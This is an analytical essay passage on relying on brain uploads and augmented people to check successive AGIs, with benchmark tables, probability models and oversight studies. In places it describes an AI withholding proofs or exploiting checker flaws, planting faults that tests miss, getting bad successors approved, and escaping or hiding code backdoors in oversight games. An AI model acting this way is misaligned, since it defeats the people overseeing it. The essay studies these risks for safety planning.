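Using narrow models wherever they are good enough would reduce what the AGI has to do. Proofreading consists of many small visual decisions, about three million for the female fly brain. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with small networks trained only for this work. The models had to spot where software had wrongly split one neuron in two or merged two into one. In the table, guessing would score 50%.

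| Tissue and error | Best of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, shown four examples | Best specialised network | Best open general-purpose model after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, wrong split | 76% | 95% | 93% |
| Mouse, wrong merge | 68% | 86% | 85% |
| Fly, wrong split | 74% | 90% | 87% |
| Fly, wrong merge | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Human, wrong split | Not tested | 85% | 83% |
| Human, wrong merge | Not tested | 67% | 77% |

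Two of the most capable AI systems of mid-2026 were clearly worse at tracing neurons than small specialised networks, so uploaders don't need an AGI for that task. But on human merge errors, the adapted general-purpose model did better than any specialised network. The trained models had seen only mouse and fly tissue, and Li and colleagues suggest that broad training supplies context that small models lack. The benchmark's full test set includes only 60 human merge-error cases, so the gap could be partly luck. If the gap is real, broader models have an advantage on unfamiliar tissue, which would include most of a human brain.

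Another precaution is to keep the AI out of the laboratory. It would propose a microscope, a stain or an equation for a type of neuron, and people would build and test it. This works when an answer is much easier to test than to find. Technicians can point a new microscope at tissue that an older one has already imaged, and modellers can compare an equation with recordings from a living cell. They cannot test a model of a whole human brain so simply. A very capable AI might also cheat on easy tests. Even if people asked it only for mathematical proofs and checked them with a program, it could selectively withhold some to mislead them, or exploit a flaw in the program.

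A third idea is to separate the AGI from the method it invents. The AGI develops a general procedure for uploading nervous tissue, and people switch the AGI off and try the procedure on worms, fish and mice before using it on any person. By the time they upload a person, they are relying on a fixed procedure with a track record. Participants in the davidad dialogue suggested testing a worm's upload by checking whether it remembers foraging habits the worm learned before the scan.

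Researchers are starting to collect suitable data. Google's *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a dataset that combines the brain activity and wiring of the same zebrafish larva. It also reports that researchers combined a map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to produce the most complete model so far of how a vertebrate brain circuit learns. This is encouraging because the fly model lacks learning.

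Still, a procedure that works on animals may fail on people. In the proofreading benchmark, the specialised network that did best on human merge errors scored 86% on mice but only 67% on humans. Animals also can't report whether their uploads have kept their values.

### Would anyone notice a bad upload?

Suppose an AGI that nobody fully trusts produces a program, and the AGI's developers announce that it is the upload of a retired judge. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two tests. Comparing the program's simulated brain activity with the judge's would provide very little evidence, because surgeons can record so few of a person's neurons. Comparing their behaviour is more useful, but the judge is dead by the time the program runs, so nobody can ask her new questions.

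The testers would therefore have to gather their evidence while she was alive. They would also have to keep it from the AGI, which could otherwise build a program to fit it. They might combine several tests:

- **Her answers.** She answers thousands of questions, and some of them again a few months later. If she agrees with her earlier self 90% of the time, a faithful upload should agree with her about as often. A score of 99% would suggest that the AGI had seen the answers.
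- **Her memory.** She describes private events that appear in no other record. A program trained on her papers would have to guess at them.
- **Her conduct over months.** Friends and former colleagues work with the upload at normal speed. They would notice within days if it could not form new memories, and might notice slower changes later. Carlsmith points out that an emulation has to keep its human motives over time, not just start with them.
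- **Her reasons.** Sandberg proposed checking whether the causes of an emulation's responses look like the normal causes in a biological brain.
- **A planted scan.** The testers try Sandberg's fake-scan exercise on the AGI's software, with a computation that only they know.

Sandberg was fairly hopeful about such tests. He cited a principle, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing. He also expected people to get better at testing as they practice telling when language models only seem to understand something.

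The principle is more convincing for a complete fake than for a real upload with one thing altered. The judge's upload might remember every case, love her children and argue exactly as she did, but be slightly more willing to believe the AGI that made it. Questions about her memories, and most questions about right and wrong, would not reveal this. Her friends might attribute any small difference to the shock of waking up as software. Character can change without much memory loss. In some forms of dementia, people treat others differently while their memory is still fairly good.

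Asking more questions helps only up to a point. If the altered trait shows in a share *p* of situations, the chance that *n* unrelated questions all miss it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 1 in 100, about 300 questions give a 95% chance of catching the trait. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, testers who asked 300 questions would miss it 97% of the time, and they would need about 30,000 for the same 95% chance. These figures assume that the testers recognise a changed answer. If the trait appears only when the upload is really deciding whether to approve an AGI, and the testers cannot simulate that decision convincingly, they could ask any number of questions without finding it.

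A lot therefore depends on who modelled the brain. If people and narrow tools did it, and the AGI only designed microscopes and managed factories, any faults in the upload would be accidental. Testers could look for them by building a second upload from the same scan with different software and checking where the two disagree. If the AGI did the modelling, it might have chosen faults that the tests would miss. But an AGI would be most useful for modelling, or at least for deciding what belongs in the model.

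The testers could trust the AGI with that job if they had good evidence about its motives. But that evidence would already give them much of what they wanted from the uploads. Carlsmith grants that good motives may in many respects be easier to create in an AI than in an emulation, because developers shape an AI's motives much more actively.

### Imitating a person without a scan

A less demanding substitute for uploading skips the brain scan. Developers record what a person says and does, train an AI to predict that behavior, and use the AI in place of an upload. In a crude version that already exists, called sideloading, one group gives a large language model a very long prompt about a particular person. The group considers the results surprisingly good.

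A more ambitious proposal from 2025 starts from a claim about alignment. Human values may be about as complicated as the minds that hold them. If so, an AI could serve one person's values reliably only if it contained a detailed working model of that person, and aligning it would amount to uploading the person gradually, by watching them. Training might go as follows:

1. Sensors record the person's brain activity along with everything the person does.
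2. An untrained network learns to predict each action from the recordings just before it, which is fairly easy.
3. The trainers supply older and older recordings, so that the network has to learn how the person decides and cannot simply read off the decision.

The proposal advises training a new network instead of starting with a large language model, because a new network is less likely to end up much smarter than the person if the training goes wrong.

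Yudkowsky objects that predicting a person is harder than being one. A person answering a question produces only one answer, but to score well, a predictor has to assign sensible probabilities to every answer the person might have given, which generally takes more computation. He compares the predictor to an alien actress playing a human, who has to be smarter than her character and whose own aims may be nothing like the character's. The proposal's response is that the argument is correct but weakens as the person becomes more predictable. If the recordings fully determined the next action, predicting it would be no harder than producing it, but nobody can currently make recordings that detailed in a living person.

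Thiergart had a similar worry in the davidad dialogue, when the organiser suggested training a giant model to predict neural activity instead of text. She suspected that models about the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 would be large enough, but that there were too few good recordings. She feared the result would be a powerful system that looked human from its inputs and outputs but worked quite differently inside and behaved unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Davidad largely agreed. He thought imitating neural activity was a little better than imitating words, because neural activity is closer to whatever produces the behaviour. But he thought an imitator would still have to generalise from past examples, whereas modellers with a good enough scan could deduce what a brain would do next.

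This is a serious weakness because anyone who checks AGIs will constantly meet cases that no past example covers. Schons took up brain emulation mainly because he hoped that learning from brains would give an AI human values, but he writes in his article for Asimov Press that he is now less certain it would, given how fast AI is developing. The 2025 proposal concedes that imitation would need considerably more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same ability, so developers who used it would probably fall behind unless their rivals had to stop.

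An AGI with access to the judge's letters and rulings could also deliver an imitation of her instead of a true upload, since imitating her would take much less work than modelling her brain. The imitation might match her sealed answers about as often as a true upload would, and the test of her private memories would probably be the first to expose it.

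## Can augmented and uploaded people be trusted?

Supporters of the ordered path trust augmented people and uploads because both start with human motives. That is a fairly good reason to trust an augmented person who is only a little more intelligent than today's best researchers, lives among other people, and has one body. It is a weaker reason to trust an upload, because its operators can edit and copy it, and so could a thief.

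In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned", unlike AI systems. They say the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and modest augmentation would leave people's emotions and brain structure largely unchanged. Salamon made a similar but more cautious claim about uploads in her talk. She said they "have our values", so they care whether the rest of us stay alive, "maybe". While showing a picture of marching soldiers, she added that human values also have downsides.

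### Augmented people

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on human motives alone. They expect any problems with augmented researchers to be manageable on three conditions:

1. The people are visibly altruistic to begin with.
2. Their intelligence rises only slowly.
3. They work in a well-designed institution that gives them the right incentives.

The first two conditions are hard to meet with the methods that might add the most intelligence, because most of those start with an embryo, which has no record of generosity. An institution could wait for the children to grow up and hire only the kind ones, but the others would be just as clever and could work for somebody else. Raising intelligence slowly with embryos would mean one small step per generation. Gene editing in adults would meet both conditions much better, if anyone could make it work. Doctors could choose volunteers with long records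 of decency and treat them in stages, while friends and colleagues watched for changes in character.

Selecting embryos for IQ might also change character directly. If the genetic correlation of −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness held at the extremes, raising the genetic part of IQ by ten standard deviations would lower the genetic part of conscientiousness by two and a half. Laboratories could select for both traits to prevent this, but they have no genetic score that predicts how someone would behave with great power.

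In the online exchange about Yudkowsky's advice to "back off and augment", a critic called him inconsistent for distrusting AI systems because nobody can take them apart and work out why they act as they do, when the same is true of brains. The critic argued that anyone frightened of machines smarter than people should not be comfortable with people of IQ 300 who still have ordinary drives for status. Another participant replied that, as pessimists see it, a language model can produce kind answers through a mechanism unrelated to kindness, so a more capable version might do anything. People, the participant said, care about one another at least somewhat, and should continue to unless someone radically rearranges their brains.

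The reply is convincing for small changes, because we have evidence from billions of people about how human brains behave. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "modestly smarter humans". They say augmented researchers would need only enough ability to design an aligned superintelligence, and would not have to become anything like one. But Benson-Tilsen's target is an IQ of 205, which is not a modest increase.

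Carlsmith doubts that human motives would be enough to make augmented people trustworthy, even if those motives survived augmentation. Power helps with almost any goal, so the usual argument that AI systems will seek it applies about as well to agents with human goals. He thinks people feel safe around one another largely because society limits what any one person can do. People's good behavior under those limits doesn't show how much of it would remain without them. There is no long record of people turning down power they could easily have taken.

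Carlsmith also notes that people may be "nice" but are not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. Developers can at least try to train an AI to accept a shutdown. An augmented researcher who had grown callous would resist one, as anyone would, and nobody would have the right to switch her off.

Most of society's limits would still apply to an augmented person, because she would have one body and would need other people to carry out her plans. The exception is the last step of route 2, when augmented people build a superintelligence and decide what it will aim for. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. Ordinary overseers would struggle to prevent one, because they could not fully understand the design they were checking. If they could, they would not have needed augmented researchers. An institution could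 instead set up several augmented teams in different countries and require each team to get the others' approval of its design before proceeding. That would protect against one corrupt team, but not against teams that conspired.

### Uploads that are useful before they are trustworthy

An upload could be worth money even if it wasn't a faithful copy of the original person. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) warned that early uploads might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage, whom engineers had gradually altered to make them work better. Such uploads would be very unlike copies of people chosen for stability, loyalty and ethics. A company or state that waited for trustworthy uploads would risk losing an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that someone would put untrustworthy uploads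 into wide use.

Shulman therefore proposed shortening the wait by having untrusted uploads help with the research needed to make trustworthy ones, while people supervised them to prevent escape or sabotage. Supervision would slow the uploads down, but he still expected large gains in speed. If trustworthy uploads were ten years away and supervised ones made the research five times faster, the wait would fall to two years, and a developer with a three-year lead could wait that long and still be ahead. As with uploads made by a limited AGI, though, the untrusted helpers might build in faults that suit them.

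### How an upload's values could change

A faithful upload starts with the original person's values but may not keep them. The most obvious danger is that editing the upload could change those values. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place has effects throughout. She thought uploads could in principle improve themselves by editing, but warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

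Engineers could also improve uploads without understanding them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how:

1. Make thousands or millions of copies of one upload.
2. Give each copy a different education, or a software change that imitates a drug, an operation or a genetic variant.
3. Test them all. Most of the software changes will have left a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few may have made one more productive.
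4. Delete the failures and start the next round from the best.

This procedure selects for performance on the test, and the upload's values can change without anyone intending it. If each round has a 1% chance of changing them without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 63%.

Shulman expected people to keep copying uploads as long as a new copy could earn more than the rent on its computer, so wages would fall until they only just covered the rent. An upload slightly less productive than its rivals could then no longer pay its rent. This competition would push owners to adopt any change that raised output, even if it raised the risk of insanity or altered values. Shulman feared that this could eventually produce a population that earlier people and uploads would consider worthless.

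The first uploads may not be the most careful people either. Scanning destroys the brain and early attempts may fail, so volunteers would tend to have a high tolerance for risk. Uploads who experimented on their own copies would also have to be willing to create many damaged minds.

Speed could change an upload even if nobody edited it. To an upload running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain, a one-minute wait for an answer would feel like nearly 17 hours. Fast uploads could converse normally with biological people only by slowing down and losing their advantage, so they would mostly live among one another. In Salamon's example of a four-year lead, they would experience 4,000 years this way. Nobody knows what a human mind would value after even 200 years, and the values of a small, isolated group might change a great deal.

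Salamon and Shulman both describe a remedy in which operators save the upload in a state they trust, run it for a limited time, then delete it and start again from the saved copy. But the new copy remembers nothing that happened after the save. If operators reset an upload every ten subjective years, its 4,000 years become 400 separate runs. A copy that spends three years reading its predecessors' notes has seven left for new work. The notes could also pass on the drift, because a copy whose values had changed would have written some of them. Operators could instead save a new version whenever the upload had learned something important, but they would also save whatever else had changed. Resets therefore suit guards and inspectors better than researchers, who are supposed to benefit from long chains of thought.

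### Copies, power and theft

Shulman's 2010 paper is mainly about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. A government could test one loyal upload exhaustively, save it, and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force. There might be enough officers to assign one to every resident, and regular resets would keep all the copies loyal.

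A dictator today depends on people who may refuse orders or reveal what they know. Suppose nine officers learn that their commander is planning a coup, and each has an even chance of reporting it. If they are different people who decide independently, the chance that all nine keep quiet is (½)<sup>9</sup>, or 1 in 512. If they are copies of one uploaded person, in the same state and facing the same situation, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is close to 1 in 2.

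Shulman also imagined two hostile powers, either of which could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. People who cared about their own lives would not strike first, but a superorganism might, because it could replace its dead with new copies once it had built the hardware.

But he also thought copies of an incorruptible upload could police a ban on dangerous technology or protect a democratic constitution. Two states that distrusted each other could form inspection teams with copies from both sides and reset them regularly, so that no inspector could use what it had learned to plan an attack. He concluded that superorganisms would make a takeover by someone with bad values more likely but destructive competition less likely.

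Carlsmith argues that nobody should assume enhanced humans are safe if they would have the same opportunities to take over as advanced AI. This argument applies more strongly to uploads than to augmented people, because an upload that can copy itself would have most of those opportunities, while an augmented person would have few. Salamon thought a single "upload clan" could take over, either economically or by hacking.

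The clan might not be working for the people who made it. Someone who steals an upload's file can run as many copies of a skilled worker as the hardware allows. If a copy refuses to cooperate, the thief can reset it to erase its memory of the attempt, then try a different argument. A thief who understood the software could edit out the copy's loyalty. In the ordered path, the most valuable target would be an upload that checks AGIs, because a rival who secretly altered it could get a dangerous system approved.

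In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Publishing research methods would make emulation safer if computers can be protected, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg were tentatively optimistic and favoured open research and open-source software. Operators could still keep the brain scans secret, even if everyone had the program that runs them.

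One proposed defence is to encrypt an upload so that it runs only in scrambled form and any direct change turns it into noise. A thief could still run it and might use its answers to train an imitation.

### Who would be uploaded first?

Every copy of an upload starts with the original person's character, so choosing that person would matter more than almost any ordinary appointment. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, drew on the selection of astronauts, judges and DNA donors to design a process with three stages:

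1. The project advertises worldwide for volunteers. It rejects anyone who is under 21 or over 65 or has had a brain injury.
2. The remaining applicants take tests of personality, values and intelligence, which the project makes long and tedious to put off anyone who is not serious.
3. The finalists live with one another and the research team for as long as the budget allows. The researchers see how they behave when they are not trying to impress, and the finalists have time to change their minds.

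The ideal candidate is happy and charitable, cares about everyone's welfare, and has little interest in power. Feygin and colleagues would exclude anyone with a violent crime conviction or certain psychiatric diagnoses, as well as the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They think the first uploads should develop safeguards for humanity, so they would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, partly in case one of them went wrong. They also want volunteers from many cultures, mainly so that people will accept the uploads more easily. Members of a mixed team would also be less likely to make the same bad decision.

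Some of their criteria are questionable. They want a rather passive person who dislikes conflict, but an upload that checks AGIs may have to reject a system that powerful people are eager to launch. The finalists would also know what was at stake, and an ambitious one might be able to fake kindness for a year. Even honest behaviour in a shared house would reveal little about how someone would act with a million copies of themselves and no one able to stop them.

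It is also unclear who would choose the candidates. Feygin and colleagues want the decision to be a global one but reject a popular election, and they admit that a much less diverse group will probably do the work. In their process, the research team observes the candidates and presumably has the most say. Whoever developed uploading first would then decide whose character the most powerful workforce in history would have. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and a relaxed attitude to being deleted, but a company short of money might care mostly about productivity.

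Operators could, however, test an upload by giving it what looked like a real opportunity to seize power. Shulman thought that such tests, together with direct observation of the software, would give a clear picture of an upload's loyalties. This partly answers Carlsmith's point that there are few chances to see people turn down power. But the operators would have to deceive the upload, and probably delete it afterwards so that it could not learn to recognise the test.

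### The moral cost of making uploads safe

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and wants to sell her as a worker. To test her, engineers let her believe she has escaped and give her fake opportunities to copy herself, rewrite her own goals or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she makes a bad choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. One stage takes 10 million subjective years, and the next, in which many copies interact, takes about 10 billion.

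Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that the makers of a safe emulation could easily commit, though they do not predict that anyone will treat uploads exactly as it describes. At least seven of these wrongs closely match measures that would make an upload safer.

| What the operators do | Why it makes the upload safer | The wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete copies and start again from a saved state | Stops values drifting | Destruction |
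| Stage escapes and offers of power | Reveals what the upload would do if free | Deception |
| Edit out unwelcome beliefs and goals | Removes dangerous motives | Brainwashing |
| Monitor its thoughts | Exposes plots | Surveillance |
| Keep it in a sealed virtual world | Prevents escape | Confinement |
| Limit its abilities | Makes a takeover harder | Stunting |
| Deny it votes and property | Stops one person's copies gaining power | Disenfranchisement |

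The other three are creating a person in order to use her, making her suffer and exploiting her labour. The last row of the table poses a dilemma. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware would win elections, but if no copy had one, a large group of thinking people would have no say in the laws that governed them.

One defence of the company is that Emma's life might be good overall and she would not otherwise have existed. Bradley and Saad reply that someone who punches a colleague has still wronged her, even if he once got her a pay rise. A pleasant life for the final Emma also doesn't help the thousands of earlier Emmas the company deleted. Another defence is that a less scrupulous rival would treat its uploads worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons like this, they create the race that each fears.

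The company also can't rely on Emma's consent, because it shapes her values before she can agree to anything, and because nobody can give informed consent to a life in which others constantly deceive them. This argument is much weaker for the upload of a particular volunteer, such as the retired judge. She is an adult with settled values before the scan, and she can agree to resets and staged tests in advance, as long as she knows that some of her experiences will be false. She may not regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

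However, the judge signs the consent form, and the upload goes through the tests. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload has to honour a contract that only the original person signed, and whether operators may terminate an upload that stops working because it no longer sees the point. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw at any time. If uploads had the same right, operators could not reset one that objected, as an upload whose values had drifted might well do. Advance consent also does little for crude early uploads, which may be confused or in pain and unable to understand what they are agreeing to.

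All this assumes that an upload can have experiences or interests of its own. Some theories hold that consciousness requires biology, and experiments may never settle the question. Bradley and Saad suggest that one could reasonably put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They think a chance below 1% that her interests are comparable to a human's would be unreasonable. Even at 1%, 10 billion subjective years of testing amount to an expected 100 million years of a person's life, or more than a million lifetimes. In a 2020 survey they cite, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% took the opposite view.

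The question will come up with animals first, since researchers will emulate mice before people. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them.

The moral problem is also a practical one, because an upload with human motives would react as a human would to learning that its friends were fake and that its operators had deleted thousands of its copies. Resets would erase its memory of particular tests, but it could still work out what the operators were doing, which would give it a good reason to turn against them. If the operators stopped using these measures, they would have to rely mostly on having chosen the right person. Salamon thought uploads would still have some advantages without tight control, such as easier coordination and perhaps longer-term thinking.

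Bradley and Saad want developers to wait until they have solved these problems, but don't claim that making safe uploads ethically is impossible. They extend the argument to advanced AI systems that have no connection with any brain, so the default path may involve the same wrongs. The case is stronger for a faithful upload, because the upload would work much like a brain that everyone agrees was conscious.

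Augmented people raise fewer of these problems because nobody doubts their moral status or can reset them. The main worry is creating children for a purpose. If a government pays for embryos to be part of an alignment project, it is creating people partly to use them, though they may also have parents who love them for their own sake. To treat them decently, the government would have to let them choose other careers, so a project that needed 1,000 augmented researchers would have to raise many more than 1,000 children.

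## Can each AGI be checked before the next is built?

Even trustworthy checkers can approve a dangerous AGI by mistake. In Route 4, they have to check every AGI between the first limited one and superintelligence, so the risk of a mistake grows quickly even if the error rate at each check is small. No experiment has used augmented or uploaded people as checkers, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary people and weaker AI models judging stronger models.

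### One turn of the loop

Nobody seems to have published a detailed procedure for route 4, but each round would need roughly these steps:

1. **Build.** Developers make an AGI only slightly stronger than the last approved one, so that the checkers have a fair chance of understanding it.
2. **Examine its behaviour.** The checkers give it ordinary work, hard choices and apparent chances to misbehave. They also read the reasoning it writes down along the way.
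3. **Examine its internal workings.** They look inside its network for the computations behind its answers, and compare these with the reasons it gives.
4. **Examine the argument for its safety.** The developers write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The checkers try to refute it.
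5. **Decide.** They approve the AGI or reject it.
6. **Put it to work.** An approved AGI helps to check the next one.

A bad result at step 2, 3 or 4 counts as a failure. For example, the AGI might exceed its permissions, conceal an ability or contain a mechanism that nobody can reconcile with its stated aims, or its safety case might have a gap. An inconclusive result also has to count as a failure, because otherwise AGIs that were harder to understand would be more likely to pass.

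If an AGI fails its check, the developers should stop every copy of it and find out what went wrong. They should then re-examine earlier AGIs built the same way, including any that helped with the check, because those may have the same fault. They should change the method before building a replacement, and test the replacement in new ways. Adjusting the rejected AGI until it passes would take less work, but it may only teach the AGI to pass the tests without fixing the fault.

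OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It also kept many other jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard. But OpenAI made these decisions about its own products. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Checkers on the ordered path would need the power to refuse an AGI that its developers wanted to launch.

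### Two earlier versions

Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of checks in a paper that the AI Alignment Forum dates to 2007. In *Chaining God*, a summary he posted to a mailing list, Armstrong (2008) argues that limited humans can guide a supremely intelligent AI, though he admits the idea "seems ridiculous". A series of AIs, each more intelligent than the one before, would connect people to the most powerful one. People would understand and trust the first AI, which would verify the second, and so on up the chain.

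Armstrong also proposed that the AI at the top predict the consequences of a moral system and that people judge whether those consequences were acceptable. He thought people were hopeless at predicting them but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he said this approach reduces the hard problem of making an AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

LessWrong's *AGI chaining* lists several drawbacks that Armstrong acknowledged. Each AI could be only as good as its predecessor could understand, development would take longer, and any restart would need an AI simple enough for people to understand. The AIs would also learn only from present human values, so Armstrong doubted that the chain would produce anywhere near the best possible future.

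In Armstrong's chain, AIs vouch for one another, so a single untrustworthy AI could vouch for every AI above it. In route 4, uploads would examine every AGI themselves.

In 2018, alignment researcher Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed a different kind of loop, called iterated amplification. Suppose a person has to audit a company too large to audit alone. She splits the job into smaller questions and gives them to several copies of an AI model. Developers then train a new model to directly produce the answers she and the copies reached together. In the next round she works with copies of the new model, which lets her take on a harder job.

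The person and her AI assistants are supposed to stay slightly more capable than the model in training, so their abilities grow along with the model's. But each new model only approximates the team it learned from, and small distortions could build up over many rounds. An upload could replace the person and answer far more of the smaller questions without AI help, which would reduce the chances for distortion.

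### Ten checks in a row

Suppose each newly built AGI has a 20% chance of being bad, and checkers catch 90% of the bad ones and pass all the good ones. Developers scrap any AGI that fails and build another. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are bad. The checkers reject 180 of those and accept the other 20, along with all 800 good ones. So 20 of the 820 accepted AGIs, or about 2.4%, are bad.

If *p* is the chance that a new AGI is bad and *d* is the share of bad ones that the checkers catch, the share of accepted AGIs that are bad is

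*b* = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

and the chance that a chain of *n* accepted AGIs contains at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For ten AGIs, that is about 22%. With 29 it would pass 50%.

The risk from accepting a bad AGI depends on whether it can influence later checks. If it can't, the last and most powerful AGI has a 2.4% chance of being bad. If it can get more of its own kind approved from then on, that chance rises to 22%. The uploads could keep the risk closer to 2.4% by acting on an AGI helper's findings only when they can confirm them.

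All these inputs are made up, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Change to the example | Chance of at least one bad AGI in ten |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Checkers catch 99% of bad AGIs | 2.5% |
| The share they catch falls steadily from 90% at the first step to 45% at the tenth | 54% |
| A second check, equally good, with independent errors | 2.5% |
| A second check whose errors correlate with the first at 0.95 | 21% |
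| Developers retrain rejected AGIs until they pass, and truly repair half | 69% |
| Developers retrain rejected AGIs until they pass, and repair none | 89% |
| Four in five new AGIs are bad | 97% |

Checkers could miss more flaws with each new AGI if the AGIs improve faster than the checkers do. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges. The judges were looking for solutions to science problems that reached the correct answer through a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was supposed to test. They missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them, and most of their remaining errors were also missed shortcuts.

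Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of bad AGIs and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss the same one with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. That is 1% with no correlation and nearly 10% with a correlation of 0.95. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations that high in panels where every member was the same AI judge. The members' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Panels that mixed families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

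The last row of the table shows that checking is not enough if most new AGIs are bad. When four in five are bad, the checkers still catch 90% of the bad ones, but 29% of the AGIs they accept are bad. Developers would have a warning, though, because they should expect about 26 rejections over the whole chain, compared with about two in the original example. Developers who have rejected far more AGIs than they expected should therefore stop the chain instead of building another.

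### How well weaker overseers do

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker AI model does as the overseer of a stronger one. They had many pairs of models play four games, in which one side tried to catch or stop the other. Then they gave each model ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player with a rating of *G* beats one with a rating of *H* with probability

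1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

so a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. From these results they calculated the chance that a whole chain of overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
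| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight at all, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The success rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so these rates are predictions from a fitted model. The stronger models in their tests were also playing a part that a prompt had given them, and a real AGI with aims of its own could be harder or easier to catch.

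In the theoretical half of the paper, Engels and colleagues calculate how many steps a chain should have. Suppose checking is easier than cheating, so that an overseer has an 800-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability. Suppose also that extra general ability helps both sides equally, and that the target is 1,200 points above the first overseer. By their formula, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, three equal steps 75%, seven steps 83% and twenty steps 76%. More steps help at first because each gap is smaller, but eventually the extra chances to fail outweigh this. If the system being checked has the advantage instead, they find that a single step is best, and even that fails more often than it succeeds.

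So route 4's small steps are a good idea only where checkers already have an advantage. A critic who argues against the AGI might give them one, and researchers have tested this most often with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with the wrong general belief about the subject. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy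 fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The debate helped, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In a larger pool of judges, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

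*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In its version of debate, one AI model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The researchers compared this with having the proposer argue for its own solution unopposed. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, adding a critic showed no benefit. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own after hearing from the critic.

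This is only a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because it rests on five pairings, but it bears directly on step 6 of the loop. An approved AGI is useful as a critic only if it can find faults that the uploads would miss and the uploads verify what it tells them. This fits with a result in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where judges tended to be more accurate when they based their verdicts on physical evidence, although the samples were small.

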